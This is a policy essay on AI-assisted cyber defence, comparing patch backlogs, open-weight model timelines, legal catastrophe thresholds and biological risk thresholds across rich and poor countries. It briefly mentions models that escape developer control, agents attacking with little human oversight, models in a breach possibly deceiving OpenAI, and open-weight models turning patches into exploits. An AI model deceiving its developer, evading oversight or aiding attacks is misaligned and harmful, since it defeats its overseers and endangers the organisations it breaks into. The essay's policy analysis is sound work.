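OpenAI is providing the billion dollars as a discount, not as cash. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that OpenAI has given no list price, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the discount is. Its value to each recipient also depends on how many there are. Split equally among 2,000 organisations, $1 billion would come to $500,000 each. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need advanced cyber tools, and split among 200,000 it would come to $5,000 each.

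Utilities can't use credits to pay staff. The Next Web observes that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers". Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* adds that many operators need more people who understand both the physical equipment and the digital threats to it.

OpenAI does offer some help of this kind through a pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that helps US state and local bodies share warnings and respond to attacks. The pilot gives a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders training and hands-on assistance. The Next Web describes the pilot as covering more than 40 states, but OpenAI used a similar figure for a meeting of utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia, not for the pilot.

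In an earlier, more encouraging case, OpenAI offered states and utilities affected by attacks on US water systems up to $1 million in credits, access to Daybreak and technical help. It reports that teams checked their code and settings, wrote patches and confirmed that the fixes worked, all without interrupting the water supply. The case shows that such help can work, but not how widely, because OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities took part.

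### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

Companies that repair their own software have made the fastest progress. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers using another Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this patching went faster than its open-source work largely because the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

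Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
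| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

In May, Anthropic could fairly say that it was too early to judge, because software makers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and most of that time remained. By November, however, all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May were at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, 61% of the flaws would still have had no known patch.

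The true figure may be better, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the reports were wrong. Of the 5,087 reports in November, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an independent check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company had also removed many duplicates from the November total, so the May total probably included some.

Other critics doubt the numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's headline figure after an August update was 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. If the maintainers are right,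 the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but they are spending scarce time sorting out exaggerated reports.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic has withheld details and expects people to trust it. Anthropic withholds them to protect users who don't have a patch yet. This is a good reason, but withholding the details prevents outsiders from checking most of Anthropic's claims until much later.

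The main difficulty now is processing flaws rather than finding them. By November Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, more than seven times as many as the company had reported, and it says many confirmed flaws are waiting because people can't process them fast enough. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Paying people to write and test patches might now help a clinic a lot, but paying for more searches would do little. OpenAI's Patch the Planet, founded with the security company Trail of Bits, is meant to help with this. ITPro reported in June that more than 30 open-source projects had agreed to take part.

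### How much time defenders have

On 16 October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open-weight model. In July AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and described it as time for defenders to prepare.

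Those estimates depend on the tests used, but other evidence also suggests a fairly short gap. In early June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By mid-August Chinese open-weight models were closing in on the best US models at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

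There is less evidence on how long repairs take. Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slower repairs and will rise as maintainers finish them.

ActiveState, which sells tools for managing open-source software, says organisations take more than 60 days on average to deal with a critical flaw. That average combines large and small organisations, so it doesn't show how long a clinic takes compared with a bank.

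The example below shows how much this difference could matter. It assumes 30 days to check and report a flaw, 14 days to write a patch, and 200 days before attackers have a comparable open-weight model. The installation times are invented, except for the 60 days, which is ActiveState's average.

| User | Days to install the patch | Days from discovery to protection | Compared with day 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
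| Cloud company running its own software | 1 | 45 | 155 days early |
| Bank | 14 | 58 | 142 days early |
| Organisation at ActiveState's average | 60 | 104 | 96 days early |
| Clinic that updates its server once a year | 365 | 409 | 209 days late |
| Old pump controller that nobody can update | Never | Never | Never protected |

On AISI's shortest estimate, four months, the average organisation would have only about two weeks to spare. Maintainers seem to have needed at least 164 days to patch most of the flaws reported by May. If the maintainer took 164 days, even the bank would be protected eight days too late. A slow maintainer therefore puts everyone at risk, while an organisation that is slow to install a patch affects only itself and whoever depends on it.

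Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios. Two weeks is about Anthropic's average time for writing a single patch. A delay that long would help a company that was almost ready, but it would make no practical difference to the clinic in the table.

The timing of OpenAI's subsidy is also awkward. OpenAI aims for defenders to use up the billion dollars in about six months, by early March 2027. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one comparable to Astra would appear in March or April. Unless OpenAI extends the offer, small utilities could run out of credits just as attackers gain the means to exploit the vulnerabilities those utilities haven't fixed.

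### When a patch helps attackers

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so an attacker can often work out what was wrong by comparing the old and new versions, which is much easier than finding the flaw from scratch.

Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of Firefox into working attacks. Mozilla's developers had published the code of these fixes but had not yet sent the update to users. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000.

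In the example, the maintainer publishes the patch on day 44. If an available model can immediately turn the patch into an attack, the clinic is exposed from day 44 instead of day 200, and for a year instead of 209 days. The bank is also exposed, but only for 14 days. Faster patching without faster installation can therefore leave the slowest users worse off while protecting almost everyone else.

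Software makers still need to fix flaws, because attackers would find many of them anyway. They can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them and make updates automatic. Anthropic recommends that software makers make updating as easy as possible and be more persistent with users who still run software with known flaws. It also advises organisations to use protections that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as a second login check and detailed records of network activity.

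### Helping people who never use the model

The strongest argument for Glasswing's choice of partners is that one repair can protect millions of people. A clinic worker whose copy of Firefox updates itself benefited from Mozilla's 271 fixes without knowing that Mythos Preview existed. Giving the clinic access to the model would have achieved much less, since nobody there could have repaired a browser.

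Some repairs matter especially to poorer countries. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes one in DHIS2 that it rates as high severity. Many health ministries in low- and middle-income countries use this open-source software to collect data from clinics. No ministry had to join Glasswing for Anthropic to examine the software, but a ministry that runs DHIS2 on its own server still needs someone to install the updates.

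Old equipment is a harder problem. Anthropic says that billions of devices use wolfSSL, a program that helps them check whom they are communicating with. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed wolfSSL, but a device gets the fix only if its manufacturer sends an update and the device can receive it. OpenAI's August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, acknowledges that operators can't patch some systems without disrupting essential services. It recommends other protections for those systems, but someone has to set up those protections too.

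Anthropic's criterion of 100 million people would also exclude a records program used by 300 clinics, even though one flaw in it could expose every patient at those clinics. Many attackers don't need a software flaw. The person who broke into more than 600 firewalls early in 2026 relied on weak passwords, which no patch would have corrected. Daybreak may be more useful against such attacks because its users can examine their own settings as well as their code.

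If developers gave everyone access, attackers would get it too. They could pose as defenders or steal a real defender's account, and small organisations with weak passwords would be the easiest to steal from. This gives developers a reason to hesitate over giving these organisations access, even though their poor security is why they need help. A security company could instead use the model on behalf of a small organisation such as a clinic. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models, but OpenAI describes them as tools for enterprises, and a clinic might not be able to afford one.

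Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models have made the debate over restricting access largely irrelevant. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. If attackers already have such a model, withholding a similar one from a clinic's IT volunteer does not protect anyone.

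That argument is less convincing for the strongest models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in cybersecurity. Restricting the strongest models still gives the bank some time. The clinic gains less from the delay, because attackers can break into a neglected server with a weaker model they may already have. For known flaws in such a server, there may never have been a defender's window.

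### Governments outside the first circle

OpenAI gave its first government briefings on GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, to US federal agencies, US states and the Five Eyes countries, according to UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government*. The Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence, are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

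Developers have since offered access to other governments and organisations. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported in June that a small number of unnamed Indian organisations had joined Glasswing. On 23 September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in November, says the alliance's core institutions have access and have used up to 300 billion tokens a month.

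Foreign defenders may not get access to a model even if the company is willing to share it. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 on national security grounds, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Two weeks later the government partly reversed the order and allowed access for more than 100 companies and institutions. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) describes them as American. A foreign ministry that had planned its defences around the model would have had no say in either decision.

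None of these announcements names a low-income country as a recipient. Some may have been included, since Anthropic did not list the 15 or more countries in its June expansion. But a state of 100,000 people could hardly meet a criterion of 100 million people with a system of its own. OpenAI made "democratizing cyber defense" the first of five aims in its April action plan, though it wrote of the threat facing "the United States and its allies".

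Governments that were not among the first to get access have asked more visibly for influence than for access. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report from the United Nations, describes developing countries calling for a larger part in writing the rules for AI. That request is broader than early use of a cyber model, and a country could join those discussions without receiving patches any sooner.

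Giving early access first to large software makers in rich countries is still defensible. A ministry in a poorer state probably uses the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so it benefits when their makers fix them. It may also lack the staff to use a model well. Leaving the state out matters most for software that only it uses, such as a tax system or population register built by a local contractor. Foreign software makers have no reason to examine that software, so unless the government or its contractor gets access to a capable model, an attacker using an open-weight model may be the first to search it for vulnerabilities.

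Small states might do better by sharing a team. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers, countries with some influence but less than the largest, are stronger when they work together. The same reasoning applies to poorer states. Ten governments that can't each employ a specialist to check a model's findings might be able to pay for one shared team, and a developer would have one set of accounts to vet instead of ten.

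## Legal definitions of catastrophe and the size of the victim

A small country that gets no early access to cyber models may also suffer losses too small to count legally as a catastrophe. Company thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, whether or not the target is hardened, whereas American state laws define catastrophe by the number of people hurt or the value of the property lost. These legal measures don't account for how well the victim was protected, and a victim with little to lose can be ruined long before its losses reach a fixed sum.

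### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must manage "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

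New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. An Illinois law takes effect the same day, and its definition is "virtually identical", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring regards the three laws together as essentially a national framework (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

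California and New York both lowered the number of people in their thresholds from 100 to 50 but kept the financial figure at $1 billion. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an early draft of SB 53 with a limit of 100 people, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that New York's original law set its limit at 100 deaths.

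### Which losses count

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight excludes many attacks. If a ransomware gang used a model to shut down every hospital in California, the attack would fall outside the second category however much damage it caused, as long as the gang was actually directing the work. The person who broke into more than 600 firewalls early in 2026 probably did enough of the planning for that attack to be excluded too. The Cairn attack is harder to classify because the operator gave the agents only brief instructions.

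The single-incident rule matters most for small victims. Suppose a model breaks into 10,000 clinics and each loses $200,000, for a total of $2 billion, twice the legal threshold. Neither state defines "single incident", but a court would probably treat the break-ins as one incident if the model released one program that spread from clinic to clinic. If they happened in thousands of separate runs, perhaps none of them would count.

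"Property" can be tangible or intangible, so stolen money and destroyed data could both qualify, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't. The wording leaves it unclear whether lost wages, delayed exports or a month without tax collection would count as loss of property. For a government, those may be the largest costs of an attack.

Both laws also exclude risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion might cover a model's explanation of how to exploit a well-known software flaw, even though a clinic that never installed the patch would still be vulnerable.

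### What the figure triggers

The figure determines which dangers a developer must write about, assess and report. Crossing it does not oblige the developer to stop work or withhold a model. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model reaches one. It must also summarise its assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models used inside the company.

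Developers must still report some harms below the figure. If a developer loses control of a model and this injures one person, the event is a "critical safety incident". In California, the developer has 15 days to report it. In New York, it will have 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

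No similar exception exists for purely financial harm. The Hugging Face breach is not known to have injured anyone, and its only known costs were for cleanup. California's law therefore probably didn't require a report, unless the models' behaviour counted as deceiving OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk, which is a separate ground for reporting.

The figure also limits SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. Employees who work on these risks are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or report that the company has broken the law. An employee worried about a model that could ruin small clinics one at a time might instead have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

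California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to publish, report or follow its own framework. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. From 2027, a California department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new oversight office can suggest changes to any part of the law in annual reports starting in 2028.

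### OpenAI's two definitions

The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is a far higher bar than the one in state law. If "hundreds" means at least two, the financial figure is at least 200 times the one in state law. But "economic damage" is broader than property damage, and the definition doesn't require a single incident, so the losses of ten thousand ruined clinics could count together if the total were large enough.

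Another rule in the framework may undo part of that advantage. OpenAI fully tracks a type of danger only if its harm would be felt immediately or would be inevitable because nobody could feasibly remedy it. Harm that builds up slowly across small victims might fail the first test. The second test depends on whose resources count, which OpenAI does not specify, since a rich country can repair damage that a poor one cannot.

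OpenAI also uses the lower legal figure in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with the law. The framework counts as "systemic" any risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. But its two upper levels for cyber ability repeat the High and Critical wording almost exactly, including "reasonably hardened" and "hardened" targets. OpenAI therefore adopted a much lower figure for harm without lowering the ability a model must have to reach either level. This is defensible if a model below those levels could not cause $1 billion of damage, but the framework gives no estimate to support that.

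OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI will involve outside organisations in rewriting the framework, and the definition of severe harm may still change.

### Europe's test without a number

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum death toll or financial loss for a systemic risk. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from how widely people use the models, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

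Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code lists the vulnerability of particular actors or groups among the things that can contribute to systemic risk, along with the number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders. It does not require a company to estimate harm to those groups separately, and each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk.

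| | California and New York | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Thousands dead or gravely injured | No figure |
| Money | More than $1 billion in property | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | No figure |
| Single incident? | Yes | No | No |
| Vulnerable groups | Not in the definition | Not in the definition | In the code of practice |

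The European test leaves more room to consider a victim's weakness, but a company can still choose its own numerical threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its public summary for the EU code, includes the American figures in its definition of systemic risk. Its account of how OpenAI identifies and analyses those risks doesn't distinguish between victims by how much they could withstand.

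The EU is stricter about harm that has already happened. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" can be a single death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, whatever the financial loss. But the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to the EU market, so harm confined to a Pacific island might not meet it.

### A billion dollars in three economies

The table uses rounded recent figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. The last column gives the loss that would be the same share of each country's GDP as $1 billion is of American GDP.

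| Country | GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP | Loss equivalent to $1 billion in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $31 trillion | 0.003% | $1 billion |
| Costa Rica | $100 billion | 1% | $3.2 million |
| Vanuatu | $1.2 billion | 83% | $39,000 |

The comparison shows how little the legal figure has to do with what a country can absorb. OpenAI's figure is larger still, at $200 billion, twice what Costa Rica produces in a year. The comparison is imperfect because GDP measures a year's production, whereas an attack can destroy property that took decades to build. The last column is also not a proposal, since nobody would call a $39,000 loss a catastrophe.

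### The attacks of 2022

Criminals attacked both smaller governments in 2022. Neither attack is known to have involved AI, and people directed them, so today's state laws would not have covered them. They are still a useful guide to how large a national crisis can be in dollars.

The ransomware group Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry in April and later demanded $20 million. The government refused to pay. It had to shut down its tax and customs systems, and press reports put the cost to businesses at about $30 million a day. On 8 May, about three weeks into the crisis, the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency. At the end of the month a second attack forced the public health service to take its systems offline, and thousands of patients missed appointments.

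At $30 million a day, businesses had lost about $600 million by the time Chaves declared the emergency. This was well below $1 billion, but it was nearly 0.9% of Costa Rica's GDP at the time. The same share of today's American economy would be about $270 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The final total is less certain. The government restored its main tax and customs systems only in June. If the daily loss had stayed the same, the total would have passed $1 billion in late May, but the daily loss probably fell as customs officers and traders got used to paper forms. Much of the cost was delayed trade, which may not count as loss of property. The Costa Rican case therefore shows that a state can reach a national emergency before its losses reach the legal figure, though they may still pass it later.

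Vanuatu is a clearer case. In November 2022 an attack took down the government's email, websites and databases for about a month. Officials worked with pen and paper and private email accounts, and some public services were badly delayed. There is no reliable figure for the cost, but even if the entire economy had stopped for a month, the lost production would have been about $100 million, a tenth of the $1 billion legal threshold.

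### Counting a poor person's dollar for more

Economists have a standard way to allow for the victim's means, called distributional weighting. A loss of $1,000 hurts a poor household more than a rich one, so the method multiplies each loss by a weight that is larger for poorer people:

weight = (average income ÷ victim's income)<sup>η</sup>

The power η sets how quickly the weight rises as income falls. When η is 0, every pound lost counts the same, and when it is 1, a loss is measured as a share of the victim's income, so someone with half the average income has a weight of 2. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to judging public spending, has used 1.3. This gives the same person a weight of 2<sup>1.3</sup>, or about 2.46, so a loss of £100 counts as about £246.

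The Green Book is meant for comparing people within Britain. The next table applies its value across countries as an illustration, using GDP per person in place of income and treating the United States as the average.

| Country | GDP per person | Weight | Loss that counts as $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $90,000 | 1 | $1 billion |
| Costa Rica | $19,000 | 7.6 | $132 million |
| Vanuatu | $3,600 | 66 | $15 million |

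With these weights, Costa Rica's losses would have passed $1 billion on the fifth day of the attack. The result is sensitive to η. The figure for Vanuatu rises to $40 million if η is 1.0 and falls to $11 million if η is 1.4, the value used in the 2023 American guidance that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025.

The choice of average income also matters. If the world average replaced the American one, a dollar lost in Vanuatu would still count for 66 times as much as a dollar lost in the United States, but all the weights would shrink. Losses in any country would then be much less likely to reach a fixed limit of $1 billion, so legislators would have to choose the limit and the average together.

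Weighting corrects for poverty but not for a country's small size. Iceland is about as rich per person as the United States, so its weight would be close to 1, yet $1 billion is roughly 3% of its economy, a larger share than in Costa Rica. Icelanders have savings and insurance, but there are few taxpayers to share the cost. Weights would suit a legislator worried about poor victims, but share of GDP would be a better measure for one worried about whole states failing.

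### Three defences of the fixed figure

The figure for people is fairer than the figure for money. Fifty-one deaths in Vanuatu count as much as fifty-one in Los Angeles. The law also allows for vulnerability indirectly, because it counts deaths rather than attacks. If the same event would kill 20 people where hospitals are good and 80 where they are poor, only the second result exceeds the limit. This answers the criticism for lethal harms, as long as developers consider places with poor hospitals in their forecasts. The figure for people doesn't help when an attack leaves people alive but without wages, records or a working government.

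Ease of enforcement, another argument for a fixed figure, explains why legislators wanted a number, but not why they chose one that ignores the victim's size. A developer with 15 days to report an incident needs a simple rule that avoids legal disputes over the value of η. A share of GDP would also be simple, because governments publish the figures. The billion-dollar limit is also less precise in practice than it looks. Most of the duties concern harm that hasn't happened yet, so the developer has to estimate the damage whatever the limit is.

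The argument that a state legislates for its own residents explains even less. SB 53 doesn't say where the victims must be, and New York's law is limited by where a model is developed, deployed or operating, not by whom it harms. Even if both laws covered only residents, those residents would include victims whom a small loss could ruin, such as a rural clinic in California that could close after losing a few hundred thousand dollars. Californians have other protection because SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws intact, but a ministry in Vanuatu would find it much harder to sue a company in San Francisco.

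A better defence is that a limit adjusted for the victim could become too broad to be useful. Suppose the law covered any loss above $1 billion or 1% of the affected country's GDP, whichever was lower. People can use a leading model almost anywhere, so its developer would have to consider the smallest economy it could affect. In Tuvalu, 1% of GDP is roughly $600,000. Nearly every capable model could cause a loss that size, so regulators would learn very little from finding that a model posed a "catastrophic risk".

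That objection is strong for forecasts but weak for reports of actual incidents, because the developer usually knows who the victim is once an incident has happened. Legislators could keep the billion-dollar threshold for deciding which risks a framework must cover, and require a report whenever a model causes a loss above 1% of the affected country's GDP, which would be about $12 million for Vanuatu. Regulators would then learn of national crises that developers can leave out under the present threshold.

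## Biological thresholds and unequal health systems

Under the state laws, a death counts the same wherever it happens, but the number of deaths in an outbreak depends partly on where people fall ill. Company thresholds for biological weapons describe who might start an outbreak and how much a model would help them. They hardly mention the people who would catch the disease or the hospitals that would treat them.

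### Detailed attackers, unnamed places

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower and a higher threshold. The lower one covers help that lets people with modest training make known weapons, and the higher one covers new and more dangerous weapons. Google's two levels both concern attackers with low to medium resources but differ in the size of the harm.

| Threshold | Attacker | Harm | Place and response |
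|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Unstated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team | At least comparable to COVID-19 | Unstated |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with basic relevant training | More frequent attacks of known kinds | Unstated |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working alone | Possibly millions of deaths | "Few available societal safeguards" |
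| Google, critical level | Low to medium resources | Severe | Unstated |
| Google, tracked level | Low to medium resources | Significant but not severe | Unstated |

Only OpenAI mentions the response, when it explains why the Critical level is so dangerous, and it doesn't say who would have access to the safeguards. Google measures harm in "reference scenarios", which may well be set in a particular place, but its framework doesn't describe them.

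Outside analysts tend to do the same. Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' biological thresholds using five scenarios, with attackers ranging from a novice to a state weapons programme. The target in all five is the "civilian population", because biosecurity researchers usually have mass-casualty events in mind.

Tests also concentrate on the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model's biological abilities and the strength of its safeguards. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. That correction helps people in every country, but this kind of test doesn't show how many would die if the safeguards failed.

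### Ebola inside and outside West Africa

During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, doctors treated the same disease in very different hospitals. Uyeki, Mehta and colleagues, in *Clinical Management of Ebola Virus Disease in the United States and Europe*, reviewed all 27 patients treated in the United States and Europe between August 2014 and December 2015. Five (18.5%) died, while reported death rates in West African treatment units ranged from 37% to 74%.

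Estimates of the Ebola fatality rate for West Africa as a whole also vary. *Factors associated with death in patients admitted with Ebola virus disease* gives 51%, based on 16 groups with more than 6,000 patients in total. *Ebola virus disease and critical illness* gives about 40%, close to the ratio of reported deaths (11,300) to reported cases (28,600).

Care in the United States and Europe was different from care in West Africa. All but one of the patients in the United States and Europe received fluids through a drip, nine had help with breathing, and five had machines doing the work of their kidneys. Some West African units had no drips, and staff in heavy protective clothing could spend only a short time with each patient because of the heat.

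But the patients were different too. Of the 27, 22 were health workers, and none were children, who are among the most likely to die of Ebola. Twenty had come by air ambulance, so they had lived long enough to make the journey. Most received experimental treatments, whose effects nobody can separate from those of ordinary care. With only 27 patients, the method used earlier for AISI's test runs gives a 95% interval of 6% to 38%, which just overlaps the lowest West African figure.

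Uyeki and colleagues estimated that up to six of the survivors would have died without advanced support for their lungs or kidneys. Six more deaths would have raised the death rate to 41%, within the West African range. If the estimate is right, intensive care could explain the whole gap between these hospitals and the West African units with the lowest death rates, but only part of the gap with the units that had the highest.

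Changes in Ebola death rates within West Africa are useful evidence because they don't require comparing foreign health workers with local families. According to *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease*, the death rate fell from about 74% at the start of the outbreak to 31–37% later. *Priorities, Barriers, and Facilitators towards International Guidelines* links the improvement to patients arriving earlier and to treatment units gaining skilled staff and supplies. In one Liberian county, *Determinants of patient survival during the 2014 Ebola Virus Disease outbreak* found that mortality fell as access to treatment rose. However, some of the sickest people may have died before reaching a hospital, which would make treatment look more effective than it was.

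It seems very likely that resources changed the death rate a good deal. A factor of two is plausible, but the data on the 27 patients can't establish it.

### COVID-19 vaccines that arrived late or not at all

For COVID-19, the best evidence concerns vaccines. By 8 December 2021, a year after the first public vaccination, 69% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with less than 4% in low-income countries. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) modelled the spread of the disease to estimate what wider vaccination would have achieved. They fitted the model to excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) in 185 countries and territories.

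Vaccines prevented about 180,000 deaths in low-income countries that year. COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to cover 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization aimed for 40% in every country. In low-income countries, meeting the COVAX target would have prevented about 82,000 additional deaths, and meeting the WHO target about 200,000.

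The study reports these as increases of 45% and 111%, measured against the deaths that vaccines had already prevented rather than all deaths. Low-income countries had about 1.09 million excess deaths from the start of the pandemic to December 2021, so the extra vaccinations would have prevented roughly 8% or 18% of those deaths. Supply was only part of the problem, since some countries also struggled to deliver doses or persuade people to take them.

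*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* gives much higher figures because it considers a more ambitious scenario. It estimates that 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries would have avoided between 54% and 94% of their COVID-19 deaths in the first months of vaccination if they had vaccinated people as fast as selected rich countries did. Receiving the same number of doses, but as early as rich countries did, would have prevented between 6% and 50% of deaths. Late help can therefore leave a country badly exposed even if it eventually receives its full share.

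However, the figures from Watson and colleagues imply that low-income countries had fewer excess deaths than high-income ones, at about 16 per 10,000 people compared with 21. This is probably mainly because poor countries have younger populations and COVID-19 mostly killed old people. An evaluator who used national income to measure vulnerability would have expected the opposite.

### What contagion changes

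Unequal health systems are not automatically a reason for companies to move their thresholds. A victim's defences help determine whether a cyberattack succeeds at all, but most of the difficult work on a biological weapon comes before any victim is involved, so a model gives a novice the same help whichever country the novice wants to attack. Safeguards that apply as soon as a model offers serious help to novices protect everyone, including people with no hospital nearby.

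Those safeguards already apply to leading models. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as past its non-novel threshold in May 2025, as a precaution, and that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year without definitive evidence. If a company already treats its models as having reached a threshold, describing a weaker victim in that threshold would add little.

Contagion makes the target baseline even less important. Suppose two countries have 10 million people each. An infected person has a 1% chance of dying in the first country, which has a strong health system, and a 3% chance in the second. A contagious disease eventually infects a fifth of each population. A non-contagious attack harms 10,000 people in only one country, and their chance of dying is the same as that of an infected person there.

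| Type of attack | Deaths if it begins in the first country | Deaths if it begins in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Contagious | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Not contagious | 100 | 300 |

The contagious disease kills 80,000 people whichever country an attacker strikes. That total is already a catastrophe, so the developer has the same reason to restrict the model either way and doesn't need to guess the target. The harm is still very unequal, since 60,000 of the deaths occur in the second country.

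The example assumes that the disease reaches both countries regardless of what anyone does. But a strong health system may stop an outbreak early. Only three of the 27 Ebola patients in the United States and Europe caught the disease there, all of them health workers caring for other patients. This is weak evidence, because most of the others were known cases when they arrived. Still, four people fell ill only after travelling from West Africa, and no epidemic followed. An outbreak that begins where laboratories are scarce could grow large before anyone identifies it, and would then threaten rich countries too. A developer who pictured an attack on a well-equipped city could therefore underestimate the deaths in rich and poor countries alike.

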